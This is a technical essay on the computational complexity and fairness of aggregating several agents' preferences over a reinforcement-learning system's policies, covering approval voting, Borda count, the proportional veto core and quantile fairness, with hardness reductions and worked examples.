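Any two of the clause's three agents want opposite actions in at least one state, and opposite actions can't both have a probability above 1/2. At most one of the three can therefore approve a given policy. If one does, the clause is satisfied by the assignment that makes each variable true when the policy takes True more than half the time. Conversely, an assignment that satisfies the clause matches exactly one of the three agents. A policy that follows the assignment gives that agent a return of 2, the highest possible, and the other two at most 1. The maximum number of approvals therefore equals the maximum number of clauses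 that can be satisfied at once.

The argument fails at exactly α = 7/8. Suppose a policy always makes x true and tosses a fair coin for y. Its return is 3/2 for the agent who wants x and y true and also for the agent who wants only x true. Both agents approve the policy, so the number of approvals can exceed the number of clauses.

Every F_i in this construction has the simple formula above, so the only hard part is choosing which agents to satisfy. A linear program can check whether any given set of agents can be satisfied together, but n agents have 2ⁿ subsets.

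### Thresholds between 1/e and 7/8

If α is at most 1/e, about 0.37, there is always a policy that every agent approves, and a linear program can find it once volume estimates have supplied the required returns. Alamdari and colleagues leave open the problem's complexity for α between 1/e and 7/8, but a construction not in their paper shows that it is NP-hard for every fixed α in this range too.

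Consider a state with ℓ actions and an objector, an agent whose only wish is that the system avoid one of them. If a policy takes that action with probability t, the objector's quantile is (1−t)^(ℓ−1), so the objector approves as long as t is at most

τ = 1 − α^(1/(ℓ−1)).

If every action has its own objectors, no policy can keep the approval of them all when α is above 1/e and ℓ is large. The ℓ probabilities add up to 1, but ℓτ is only about ln(1/α), which is below 1. Every policy must therefore take at least one action with probability above τ, and that action's objectors will not approve of it.

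This can force a choice at every edge of a graph with n vertices. Each edge becomes a state, as before, but with many dummy actions in addition to the two vertex actions. In that state, each vertex action gets n+1 objectors and each dummy action gets 2(n+1). A policy loses the fewest approvals in a state by exceeding τ for exactly one of the two vertex actions. Any other choice loses at least n+1 more.

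Finally, the construction adds one agent per vertex, who dislikes that vertex's action in every state where it is available. These n agents are too few to make up for n+1 lost objectors, so a winning policy still exceeds τ for exactly one vertex action per edge. It takes that action with probability at least 1 − ln(1/α), since all the others stay within τ. If ℓ is greater than n/(α(1−ln(1/α))), random policies rarely take the action that often, so that vertex's agent disapproves of the winning policy.

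The policy can avoid the other vertices' actions entirely, and their agents then approve it. No edge joins two of these vertices, because the policy exceeds τ for one end of every edge. The vertex agents who approve a winning policy therefore form a largest independent set.

For the graph with edges 1–2 and 2–3 and α = 1/2, 20 actions per state are enough. τ is then 3.6%, and the vote has 304 objectors and 3 vertex agents. The winner loses 4 objectors in each state and gets 298 approvals, two of them from the agents for vertices 1 and 3.

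The large number of actions matters. If each state has only two actions and the next state is random, a policy that chooses between them by a fair coin toss in every state has quantile 1/2 for every agent, so every threshold up to 1/2 is easy.

### How close a fast algorithm can come

The extreme limit on approximation applies to plurality but not to approval voting. An agent approves a policy drawn uniformly from the polytope with probability 1−α, because only that share of policies reaches the required quantile. With n agents, a random policy therefore gets (1−α)n approvals on average. If the operator draws repeatedly and keeps the most approved policy, that policy very likely gets close to this many approvals or more. Since no policy can get more than n approvals, this guarantees roughly a fraction 1−α of the maximum, however many agents there are. At α = 0.9 the guarantee is only a tenth,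 which a single random draw achieves on average without using the agents' preferences.

For α above 7/8, the MAX-2SAT reduction limits how closely an efficient algorithm can approximate the maximum number of approvals. A policy with k approvals yields an assignment that satisfies at least k clauses, so an algorithm that guaranteed some fraction of the maximum number of approvals would guarantee the same fraction for MAX-2SAT. Austrin proved in *Balanced Max 2-Sat Might Not be the Hardest* that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing a fraction above a threshold between 0.9401 and 0.9402 is NP-hard.

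In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of labels, and each constraint links two variables so that the label of one determines the label of the other. Checking whether all the constraints can hold is easy, because choosing a label for one variable determines the labels of all the variables connected to it. But Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to tell games in which almost all the constraints can hold from games in which almost none can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as a claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is acceptable.

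OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes the proof as a deterministic polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, to unique games. Together with Austrin's theorem, the proof implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 0.9402 of the maximum number of approvals when α is above 7/8. This is an inference from the three results, since none of the sources applies the proof to voting over policies.

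Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026) draw a similar inference in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, about the problem of splitting a graph into two parts with as many edges as possible between them. Their hardness theorem assumes the Unique Games Conjecture and a condition slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and they note that the second assumption alone is enough if OpenAI's proof is correct.

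The limit for approval voting can also be derived another way. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that OpenAI has direct proofs of optimal hardness for all constraint satisfaction problems, which do not rely on the conjecture. MAX-2SAT is one of these problems.

The new limit is only slightly lower than the old one. Håstad had already shown, without relying on any conjecture, that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 21/22 (about 0.955) of the maximum for MAX-2SAT.

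For MAX-2SAT itself, 0.940 is exactly the right figure. *Tight approximability of MAX 2-SAT* (2023) proves that an algorithm by Lewin, Livnat and Zwick achieves the fraction in Austrin's theorem. The algorithm uses semidefinite programming, which replaces the true-or-false values with vectors, and then rounds the vectors back to true or false. Buhai and colleagues note that Prasad Raghavendra proved this technique is the best possible for every constraint satisfaction problem, given the Unique Games Conjecture.

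But Raghavendra's theorem covers constraints that each involve a few variables, and whether an agent gets its required return can depend on what the system does in every state, so the theorem doesn't give an algorithm for approval voting in general. At α = 0.9, the arguments above don't settle the range between 0.1 and 0.94.

For α between 1/e and 7/8, the construction with dummy actions gives no useful limit. In the example with 307 agents, a policy that lost both approving vertex agents would still have 296 of the 298 possible approvals.

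### One yes-or-no variable per agent

Alamdari and colleagues find the winner with a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. They first rescale each agent's returns so that the worst policy earns 0 and the best earns 1, which changes nobody's ranking. The program then chooses a point x in the occupancy polytope and a variable a_i, equal to 0 or 1, for each agent i, so as to

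maximise Σ a_i, subject to a_i · F_i⁻¹(α) ≤ J_i(x) for every agent i.

If a_i is 1, agent i must get its required return. If a_i is 0, the constraint becomes 0 ≤ J_i(x), which is always true after the rescaling. If several policies satisfy the same agents, Alamdari and colleagues choose the one with the highest total return, so that no other policy is better for one agent without being worse for another.

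Solvers usually tackle such programs by branch and bound. They first let each a_i take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Its optimum is an upper bound on the number of approvals, because it counts an agent with half the required return as half an approval. If some a_i is a fraction, solvers create two branches, one with a_i = 0 and one with a_i = 1, and bound each in the same way. They discard a branch once its bound is no higher than the number of approvals for the best policy found so far.

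For the graph with edges 1–2 and 2–3 and α = 1, the first linear program has an optimum of 2 and reaches it with whole numbers, so the solver can stop there. In other cases the bound can be very loose. If there are 50 agents and each conflicts with every other, a coin toss in every state gives each agent half its highest return, so the bound is 25, although no policy gets more than one vote. When bounds stay this loose throughout the search, the solver can discard few branches early, and the number it has to examine may grow exponentially with the number of agents.

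Each agent adds a yes-or-no variable, but states and actions do not. The warehouse simulation has 1,458 state-action pairs, but their occupancies are continuous variables. Its ten agents give only 1,024 combinations of yes and no, so solving a separate linear program for each combination would have been feasible. The simulation's short running times are therefore weak evidence about votes with hundreds of agents. Alamdari and colleagues expect that going beyond thousands of agents, states and actions will require better algorithms.

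Finding the winner can still be easy with many agents. Agents with identical rewards always approve the same policies, so one yes-or-no variable, weighted by the number of agents, can represent them all. If a million people fall into 20 such groups, the problem needs only 20 variables.

Finding the winner is also easier when the polytope has few dimensions. In the single-warehouse example the polytope is a triangle, and a straight line separates the policies that meet an agent's required return from those that don't. At least one winning policy always lies where two lines cross, counting the triangle's sides as lines. With 1,000 agents there are at most 502,503 crossings, and a computer can check them all. The problem is hard only when there are both many distinct agents and many dimensions.

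If the solver runs out of time, it can still report the best policy it has found and its current upper bound. If the policy has 43 approvals and the bound is 44, the policy has at least 97% of the maximum. The 0.9402 limit rules out an efficient algorithm that guarantees 97% on every input, but a solver can still certify that a policy reaches 97% on a particular input.

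## Borda count over policies, and what an approximation ratio fails to preserve

Under α-approval, it makes no difference how far a policy exceeds an agent's threshold. Borda count uses the agent's whole ranking. Alamdari and colleagues carry it over to policies by replacing its points for lower-ranked options with quantiles:

Borda(π) = Σ F_i(J_i(π)),

where the sum is over all n agents. The winner is the policy with the highest score, which can be at most n. Halpern and colleagues show that reward learning for language models ranks answers by a similar score.

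In the single-warehouse example, inspecting only when the warehouse is faulty scores 3/8 + 3/4 = 9/8. Inspecting every day and never inspecting score 1 each, because each is one agent's first choice and the other's last.

Plain sampling is accurate enough to compute these scores, but finding the winner is harder.

### Why each return distribution is S-shaped

The slope of F_i at a return v is proportional to the size of the slice of the polytope where agent i's return is exactly v. Take two slices, A and B. The polytope is convex, so the midpoint between any point of A and any point of B also lies in the polytope, and its return is halfway between the two. The halfway slice therefore contains all these midpoints. If the slices have k dimensions, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a lower limit on its size:

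vol(halfway slice)^(1/k) ≥ ½ vol(A)^(1/k) + ½ vol(B)^(1/k).

The kth root of the slice size is therefore a concave function of the return, so it can't rise again once it has fallen. The slices grow until the return reaches its most common value, called the mode, and shrink after that, so F_i is convex below the mode and concave above it.

In the three-action triangle, where t is the probability of playing action a, an agent who wants only a has the curve 1 − (1−t)², which is concave throughout. An agent who only objects to a has return v = 1−t and the curve v², which is convex throughout.

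### Many peaks

The Borda score can have local peaks below its highest one because the F_i can have convex parts. If every F_i were concave, the score would be too, and any local peak would be the highest. Suppose that in the triangle 1,000 agents object to a, 10 object to b and 10 object to c. "Always a" is a local peak, although it scores only 20 and "always b" scores 1,010. Moving a probability s from a to b adds 1000s² to the score and subtracts 10(2s−s²), so any shift below about 2% lowers it. A search that moves in small steps would stop at "always a".

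Here the operator can simply compare the three corners. With many states, there may be as many peaks as deterministic policies.

In 2024 Alamdari and colleagues called the complexity of finding a Borda winner an open question. They suspected that the problem is NP-hard because it resembles one in Udell and Boyd's *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* (2014). Udell and Boyd call a function sigmoidal if it is convex up to some point and concave after it, though either part may be missing. They prove that maximising a sum of such functions over a convex set is NP-hard by adding a penalty x(x−1) for each variable x between 0 and 1. The penalty is zero only at 0 and 1, so it forces yes-or-no choices.

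This proof doesn't settle the question for Borda count. The function x(x−1) falls before it rises, which no return distribution does. The proof also relies on constraints that an occupancy polytope may not have.

### A reduction from graph cuts

A construction not in either paper shows that finding a Borda winner is indeed NP-hard. It starts from the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Each vertex becomes a state with two actions, yes and no. There is one more state, the anchor, with the same two actions, and the next state is always random. For a graph with m edges, the agents are as follows:

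- 24m + 1 agents want yes in the anchor.
- Each vertex gets six trios of agents for every edge it has. In a trio, two agents want no in both the anchor and the vertex's state, and the third wants yes in the vertex's state.
- Each edge gets 12 agents who want yes in the anchor and at both ends of the edge. It also gets five agents for each end who want no there.

Only 24m agents want no in the anchor. If the probability of yes there rises by a small amount, each of them loses at most that amount, and each of the 24m + 1 agents in the first group gains that amount. Every winning policy therefore always chooses yes in the anchor.

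If x is the probability of yes in a vertex's state, a trio's quantiles add up to (1−x)² + x = 1 + x(x−1), where x(x−1) is the penalty used by Udell and Boyd. There are enough trios to make the total score convex in each vertex's x, so moving each x in turn to whichever of 0 or 1 scores higher never lowers the total.

The agents for an edge then contribute as follows:

| Actions at the two ends | The 12 agents | The other 10 agents | Total |
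|---|---|---|---|
| Both no | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| One yes, one no | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Both yes | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Each edge between the groups adds 3 points, so the highest score is 48m + 1 plus three times the largest possible number of such edges. Every F_i here has a simple formula, so the difficulty, as with α-approval, doesn't come from computing volumes.

The construction also limits approximation. Håstad proved that guaranteeing more than 16/17 of the largest cut is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee 99.9% of the maximum Borda score unless P = NP.

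A rough approximation is easy, however. For any agent, the quantile of a random policy is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so it averages 1/2. A random policy therefore scores n/2 on average, which is at least half the maximum. General sums of sigmoids have no such guarantee, and a working draft of *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* describes maximizing them as NP-hard even approximately.

### Staying above the mode

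If every agent's return is at or above its mode, every F_i is in its concave part. The policies that meet this condition form a convex region, and convex optimisation can find the best of them efficiently. To do this in the warehouse simulation, Alamdari and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each agent's sampled returns and used a linear program to check that some policy gives every agent its modal return. They then replaced the concave parts with straight segments, so that a second linear program could find the policy.

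The check can succeed even if the winner lies outside the region. Suppose there are two states with actions yes and no, and the next state is random. Of 100 agents, 99 want yes in both states and the other wants no in both. Each agent's mode is halfway between its lowest and highest returns, so the region contains only policies whose two probabilities of yes add up to 1. Every such policy gives every agent quantile 1/2 and scores 50, while always choosing yes scores 99.

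In the simulation with ten agents, the Borda policies had an average Gini index of 0.10, where 0 means all agents do equally well. The average was 0.06 for the rule that maximises the lowest quantile and 0.20 for the rule that maximises the sum of returns. The requirement that every agent reach its mode could partly explain why the Borda outcomes were this even.

Udell and Boyd's form of branch and bound doesn't have this requirement. It gets an upper bound by replacing each F_i with its concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below F_i, and maximising the sum of the envelopes, which is a convex problem. It branches by splitting the range of one agent's return in two, which tightens the envelopes.

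In the example with 99 agents against one, solving the first convex problem bounds the maximum between 98.998 and 99.002. In the worst case, the number of convex problems to solve grows exponentially, but on random auction problems with 10 to 500 goods, Udell and Boyd needed to solve between two and nine on average.

### Rounding returns

Alamdari and colleagues also give a mixed-integer linear program. As in the program for α-approval, returns run from 0 to 1, but this program rounds them down to a multiple of a step size ε. For each agent and each multiple kε, a binary variable records whether the agent's return is at least kε. If it is, the policy's score rises by the increase in F_i between (k−1)ε and kε. For each agent, these increases add up to the agent's quantile at the rounded return.

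With ten agents and ε = 0.01, this takes 1,000 yes-or-no variables, compared with ten for α-approval. The solver finds a policy whose score is at least the best total after rounding. As Alamdari and colleagues note, that score isn't guaranteed to be at least a fraction 1−ε of the maximum, because a quantile can rise steeply within one step.

Suppose there is one state with 100 actions, and each of 100 agents wants a different action. Playing all the actions equally often gives each agent a return of 0.01 and a quantile of 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, about 0.63, so this policy scores 63, the maximum. With ε = 0.1, all these returns round down to zero. The program instead chooses a policy that plays ten actions, each a tenth of the time. That policy scores 10, about 16% of the maximum, and gives 90 agents a return of zero.

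Rounding quantiles instead of returns would avoid this. The program would find the returns at which each agent's quantile reaches ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on, and use them as its thresholds. Rounding would then lose at most ε per agent, or εn in total. Since the maximum score is at least n/2, the policy found would score at least 1−2ε times the maximum, apart from errors in estimating the F_i. In the example with 100 actions, it would score at least 60. The solver could still take exponential time.

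### A high score for an ignored wish

A policy is q-quantile fair if its quantile is at least q for every agent. Alamdari and colleagues prove that such a policy has at least a fraction q of the maximum Borda score, because its n quantiles add up to at least qn and no policy can score more than n.

The result is useful when q is high. If some policy has quantile 0.95 for everyone, its score is within 5% of the maximum. But q is only guaranteed to reach about 1/e, or 37%, which is less than a random policy achieves on average.

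The policy that guarantees 1/e is the centroid, the average of all the points in the polytope. It doesn't depend on the agents' preferences at all. Suppose there are one state and ten actions, and every agent wants action a. The centroid plays each action 10% of the time, so each agent's quantile is

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61.

The centroid therefore gets 61% of the maximum score, although it plays the action everyone wants no more often than each of the nine that nobody wants. A policy with a much better ratio can still involve a large loss. Playing action *a* 40% of the time gives 99% of the maximum, and with 100 actions, playing it only 5% of the time is enough to do the same.

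A final linear program corrects this by maximising the sum of returns while keeping every agent's return at least as high as under the current policy. Like the tie-break for α-approval, this makes the result Pareto-optimal, because any policy that was better for one agent and worse for none would also meet the constraints and have a higher sum. The Borda score can't fall, because no agent's return does. In the example, the program moves from the centroid to "always a".

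This step doesn't protect large majorities. Suppose 99 agents want a and one wants b, again with ten actions. Playing a 40% of the time and b 60% is already Pareto-optimal, so the final step changes nothing. This policy scores 99.0, and the maximum is 99.97. The exact Borda winner plays a about 64% of the time and b about 36%, so the single dissenter's large share comes partly from the rule itself. The approximation accounts for the drop in a's share from 64% to 40%.

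### Lessons from Dodgson's rule

In this last example, 99 agents prefer "always a" to every other policy. An option that wins a majority against each alternative is a Condorcet winner, and Borda count can fail to choose one even when it is computed exactly.

Charles Dodgson proposed a rule in 1876 that always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. An option's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps of adjacent options in the voters' rankings needed to make it a Condorcet winner. The option with the lowest score wins. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding this winner is NP-hard.

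*On the approximability of Dodgson and Young elections* (Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues, 2012) treats an approximation of such a rule as "a voting rule in its own right". It gives two efficient algorithms. With m options, each algorithm's score is at least the true score and at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m−1) times the true score.

Both algorithms still elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Its Dodgson score is zero, so an approximation with any finite ratio must also score it zero, while every other option scores more. The Borda ratio gives no such guarantee, because it compares scores with the maximum rather than with zero. Minimising the shortfall n − Borda(π) would select the same winner as maximising Borda(π), but a policy that every agent likes best would then score zero, so an algorithm with any finite ratio would have to choose such a policy if one exists. The centroid has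 a shortfall of 0.39n in the unanimous example, so it would not satisfy any finite ratio.

The two Dodgson algorithms also differ in whether moving an option up in a voter's ranking can make its score worse. This can happen with the greedy algorithm but not with the one that solves a linear program. Caragiannis and colleagues construct an election in which four of six voters move an option up two places. Higher scores are worse, and the option's greedy score rises from 7 to 10 while its true score stays at 7.

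An approximation can also avoid a flaw in the original rule. Under Dodgson's rule, a winner can lose because some voters rank it higher. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2014), in *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson’s Voting Rule*, remove this flaw by adding winners, so that an option that wins one election also wins every election that differs only by ranking that option higher. The resulting scores are at most twice the true Dodgson scores, and no approximation without the flaw can achieve a smaller ratio. Computing them takes exponential time, but an efficient version has a ratio of order log m.

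Other properties require much larger ratios. Dodgson's rule can change its winner when every voter is duplicated. Any approximation that avoids this has a ratio of at least order m log m. A scaled version of Nicolaus Tideman's simplified Dodgson rule achieves that order. If clones of an option must not affect the result, the ratio has to grow with the number of voters.

An approximation ratio also doesn't show how often a substitute picks the same winner as the original rule. *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* (2010) recommends two variants partly because they would almost certainly choose the same winner as Dodgson's rule. But Caragiannis and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard in the worst case even to distinguish the unique Dodgson winner from an option near the bottom of the Dodgson ranking.

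Caragiannis and colleagues argue that such mistakes matter little, because they arise when the options have very similar scores and are about equally close to being Condorcet winners. This argument is weaker for Borda count over policies. With ten actions and a unanimous favourite, a policy that plays the favourite 40% of the time scores within about 1% of one that always plays it.

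## Two fairness rules that become tractable once volumes can be estimated

The proportional veto core and quantile fairness can both be reduced to a minimum return for each agent. Once these minimums have been computed from volume estimates, a linear program finds a policy that meets them all, without a search over groups of agents. Finding the winner under α-approval or Borda count is hard even when every return distribution has a simple formula, because helping some agents can mean giving up on others, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents.

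### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

Suppose that 60 people rank three options in the order a, b, c, and 40 people rank them b, c, a. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on what the options are. If the options are presidents, b would face constant opposition from 60% of the public. If they are meeting times, choosing a would leave the hall half empty, while most people could probably attend b.

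For cases of the second kind, Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 that any x% of the voters should be able to veto x% of the options. With m options and n voters, a group of k voters can veto ⌈mk/n⌉ − 1 options, the largest whole number below mk/n. A group blocks an option if it can use its vetoes so that every remaining option is one that all its members prefer to the blocked one. The proportional veto core consists of the options that no group blocks. In the example, the 40 people can veto one option and all prefer b and c to a, so they block a. Everybody prefers b to c, so the whole electorate blocks c, which leaves only b in the core.

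Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option. No smaller core can guarantee this when veto power depends only on a group's size. Rounding can greatly affect the core's size. In one of Ianovski and Kondratev's examples, adding a fifth voter to an election with four voters and five options enlarges the core from one option to four, largely because every group loses one veto.

Volumes make rounding unnecessary. Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, extended the core to continuous sets of options, and Alamdari and colleagues applied the extension to policies. A group S of the n agents blocks a policy if all its members prefer every policy in some region to it, and the region fills at least

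1 − |S|/n + ε

of the occupancy polytope. The small number ε, between 0 and 1/n, makes blocking slightly harder, which leaves room for estimation error.

Suppose three agents each want a different action in the three-action triangle, and ε is negligible. A single agent blocks a policy if it prefers more than two thirds of the triangle to that policy, which happens when its action has a probability below 18.4%. Two agents together block a policy if they both prefer more than a third of the triangle to it. The policies they both prefer form a smaller triangle whose side equals the probability of the third action, so they block any policy that plays the third action more than 57.7% of the time. The core is the hexagon of policies within these limits, which fills 19% of the triangle.

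A policy in the core gives each agent a quantile of at least 1/n − ε. Larger groups get more if they agree. If 70% of the agents have the same preferences, each of them gets a quantile of at least 0.7 − ε. Chaudhury and colleagues also cover groups that agree only roughly. If a share α of the agents never differ by more than δ in the quantile they give any policy, each of them gets at least α − 2ε − 3δ.

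A policy can be in the core even when another policy would be much better for every agent. All the agents together block a policy only if a share ε of the polytope is better for everyone. If every agent wants the 243-state system, in which actions don't affect later states, to accept in every state, a policy that accepts 60% of the time is in the core for any practical ε, because only about 3 in 100 million policies are better. Alamdari and colleagues infer that no alternative can raise everyone's return by more than ε over a policy in the core, but here always accepting would raise it by 0.4.

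Vetoes over a finite list can have a similar gap. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) studies a version that weights each candidate by its share of first-place votes. A candidate can tie for the win even if every voter prefers the same rival, and Rossi closes this gap by adding a small weight to every candidate. That remedy has no direct counterpart for policies, since a single point has no volume. Choosing the final policy with a linear program closes the gap instead, by ensuring that no other policy gives everyone a higher return.

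### Slicing the polytope

Chaudhury and colleagues prove that the continuous core is never empty by constructing a member of it. For linear returns, the construction becomes an algorithm:

1. The first agent finds a cutoff return v₁ such that the policies at or below it fill a share r = 1/n − ε/(n+1) of the polytope. The algorithm removes these policies.
2. Each later agent does the same with the region that is left, removing the same share of the original volume.
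3. After all n agents have had a turn, a share nε/(n+1) of the polytope remains. In the version for policies, a linear program picks the policy there with the highest sum of returns.

The operator finds each cutoff by binary search, estimating the volume of the slice below a trial return and raising or lowering that return until the slice has the right size. Each cut adds one linear constraint, so the remaining region is always a polytope.

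Any surviving policy x is in the core. Suppose all members of a group S prefer every policy in a region B to x. None of them removed any part of B, because each agent removes its least preferred policies first and would have removed x before anything in B. The slices they removed don't overlap, so together they fill r|S| of the polytope, which leaves at most 1 − r|S| for B. This is less than 1 − |S|/n + ε, so S can't block x.

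### How much error ε can absorb

The same argument works for slices of unequal size, as long as each is larger than (1−ε)/n and smaller than 1/n of the polytope. The lower limit keeps the surviving policies in the core, and the upper limit ensures that some policies survive. With 10 agents and ε = 0.05, a slice can take between 9.5% and 10% of the polytope. Aiming for 9.75% leaves a margin of 0.25 percentage points on each side. Plain sampling is easily accurate enough for this, since estimating the size of such a slice from 500,000 uniformly drawn policies gives a standard error of 0.04 percentage points.

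Chaudhury and colleagues' pseudocode has a much looser tolerance than their proof allows. It accepts any slice within ε of the target, which here means anything from 4.5% to 14.5% of the polytope. If each slice took 14%, seven agents would remove 98%, leaving too little for the eighth. An agent whose slice took only 4.5% could end up with a quantile below the promised 5%. A tolerance of ε/(2n) around the midpoint would avoid both problems.

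Alamdari and colleagues warn in a footnote that overestimating a cutoff can leave no policies at all, so the operator should check that the region isn't empty. They also express the binary search's precision in terms of returns, which can be misleading in high dimensions. In the 243-state system with equal weights, the slice below a return of 0.476 is 10% of the polytope, but lowering the cutoff by 0.01 shrinks it to 3.4%. The search should stop when the volume is close enough to its target. Reaching the precision needed here takes only about 12 halvings.

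The operator can also run the whole procedure on one large sample. Each agent in turn removes the remaining policies it likes least, up to 9.75% of the original sample, and its cutoff is its highest return among the policies it removed. After ten turns, 2.5% of the sample is left, so the region can't be empty. But the precision required rises steeply with the number of agents, because ε must be below 1/n. With 1,000 agents who all take separate turns, a slice is about 0.1% of the polytope and the margin is less than 0.00005 percentage points.

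### The order of the agents

The order can have a large effect on the result. In the triangle with three agents, as ε shrinks to zero, the algorithm ends at a single policy:

| Turn | Probability of the agent's own action | Agent's quantile |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 0.33 |
| Second | 24% | 0.42 |
| Third | 58% | 0.82 |

The first agent uses part of its veto on policies that another agent would have removed anyway. By the last turn, the others have removed many of the policies the last agent dislikes, so it can use its whole veto on the rest. The six orders lead to the six corners of the hexagon, so all the outcomes are in the core, but whoever sets the order decides which agent benefits most.

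Moulin's procedure for lists has the same weakness. Voters take turns striking out copies of the candidate they like least, and different orders can elect different candidates. According to *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023), a candidate is in the core exactly when some order elects it. Ianovski and Kondratev show that with many voters, few candidates and random preferences, the core contains half the candidates on average.

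The proposed rule lets all voters veto at the same time. Each candidate starts with one unit of capacity, and every voter uses up the capacity of their least preferred remaining candidate at the same constant speed. Rossi describes a related simultaneous-veto rule that replaced an earlier one whose result depended on the order of the voters.

A similar approach is possible for policies, although neither Chaudhury and colleagues nor Alamdari and colleagues describe one. Each agent could take many turns and remove a thin slice each time. The proof still works because an agent's slices never overlap with anyone else's and add up to the same total. In the triangle, the gap between the highest and lowest probability falls from 39 percentage points with one round to 15 with ten rounds and 5 with 100. The number of binary searches grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

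One could also compute the entire core and choose from it by some even-handed criterion. For lists, Ianovski and Kondratev give an algorithm that avoids checking every coalition by turning the question into a network flow problem. It runs in time proportional to m times the larger of n³ and m³, or about a trillion steps for a list of 1,000 sampled policies. Chaudhury and colleagues know of no extension to continuous sets.

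### The federated-learning experiments

Chaudhury and colleagues developed the continuous core for federated learning, in which several parties train one model together without sharing their data. Their existence proof covers neural networks, but the slicing algorithm doesn't, because the set of models an agent wants to remove no longer has flat sides. Their experiments therefore use a finite list of models, starting with one trained by FedAvg, a standard method. Each agent adds models in the direction that improves its own results fastest. The agents then take turns striking their least preferred models, and the server chooses the remaining model with the highest total utility.

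The experiments used two sets of images, MNIST with 10 agents and CIFAR-10 with 100. Rotating the images by different angles for different agents created eight, four or two groups with similar data. The measure of fairness was the lowest rank that any agent gave the chosen model, as a fraction of the list:

| Groups of agents | MNIST, veto core | MNIST, best other method | CIFAR-10, veto core | CIFAR-10, best other method |
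|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Total utility was about the same for all methods. The improvement in fairness is consistent but small, and the results have no error bars. The ranks are also relative to a list that the veto method itself built around one good model, so a rank of 0.95 doesn't mean that an agent prefers the result to 95% of all possible models. The core guarantees an agent a rank of only about 0.1 with 10 agents and 0.01 with 100, which doesn't explain ranks this high, and even FedAvg reached at least 0.79. The experiments show that veto rules can work well on a short list, but no volumes were estimated in them.

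### Why everyone can have a quantile of 1/e

With many agents, a guarantee of 1/n for each is weak. Quantile fairness aims for a high quantile for every agent, however many there are. Alamdari and colleagues took the idea from work by Babichenko and colleagues on dividing indivisible goods, where a guarantee of 1/(2e) is possible if an unproved conjecture in combinatorics holds. For policies, Alamdari and colleagues prove a guarantee of 1/e, which is twice as high and doesn't depend on a conjecture.

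The proof that the polytope's centroid achieves this uses an inequality that Branko Grünbaum published in 1960. It states that if a flat cut through the centroid divides a convex body in d dimensions, each part has at least

(d/(d+1))ᵈ

of the volume. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Divide the polytope into slices on which an agent's return is constant, and replace each slice with a round ball of the same size. This changes neither the distribution of returns nor the return at the centroid. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the radius of the balls is a concave function of the return, so the new body is still convex.
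2. Consider which convex body has the smallest share of its volume below the centroid. To balance the larger share above, the volume below has to reach far down. The thinnest shape that convexity allows is a cone with its tip at the lowest return.
3. The centroid of a cone lies d/(d+1) of the way from the tip to the base. The part on the tip's side is a copy of the whole cone, shrunk by that factor in each of d directions, which gives the formula.

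The formula gives 4/9 in two dimensions and falls towards 1/e, about 0.368, as d grows. It applies to cuts in every direction, so the centroid gives each agent at least this quantile, whatever their rewards.

### A sign error in the example of tightness

Alamdari and colleagues also prove that no better guarantee is possible in general, but the example in their proof has a sign error. It has one state, ℓ actions and ℓ agents, with a reward of 1 for agent i when the system takes action i. Under any policy, some action has a probability of at most 1/ℓ, so the corresponding agent has a return of at most 1/ℓ. They then compute the volume of the policies that give this agent a return of at least 1/ℓ, which is (1−1/ℓ)^(ℓ−1), but a quantile measures the volume of the policies that give a return of at most 1/ℓ.

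With three actions, the volume in the proof is 4/9 and the even mix gives all three agents a quantile of 5/9, so the example doesn't show that 4/9 is the limit. As ℓ grows, the quantile of the even mix in this example rises towards 1 − 1/e, about 0.63.

The example works if the rewards are reversed, so that agent i loses a point when the system takes action i. Under any policy, some action i has probability x_i of at least 1/ℓ. The policies that agent i likes no better are those that play action i at least as often, and they fill a share (1−x_i)^(ℓ−1) of the polytope. Agent i's quantile is therefore at most (1−1/ℓ)^(ℓ−1), which is 4/9 for three actions. The even mix gives every agent exactly this quantile, so the theorem is correct.

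### Searching for the highest common quantile

The centroid ignores what the agents want, and a much better policy may exist. The max-quantile rule maximises the lowest quantile that any agent receives. Alamdari and colleagues find the winner by binary search. For a trial value q, the operator computes each agent's required return F_i⁻¹(q), and a linear program checks whether some policy meets all the requirements:

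J_i(x) ≥ F_i⁻¹(q) for every agent i, with x in the occupancy polytope.

If such a policy exists, the operator tries a higher q; if not, a lower one. Ten trials locate the highest q to within a thousandth. Since many policies may achieve that q, a final linear program picks the one with the highest sum of returns.

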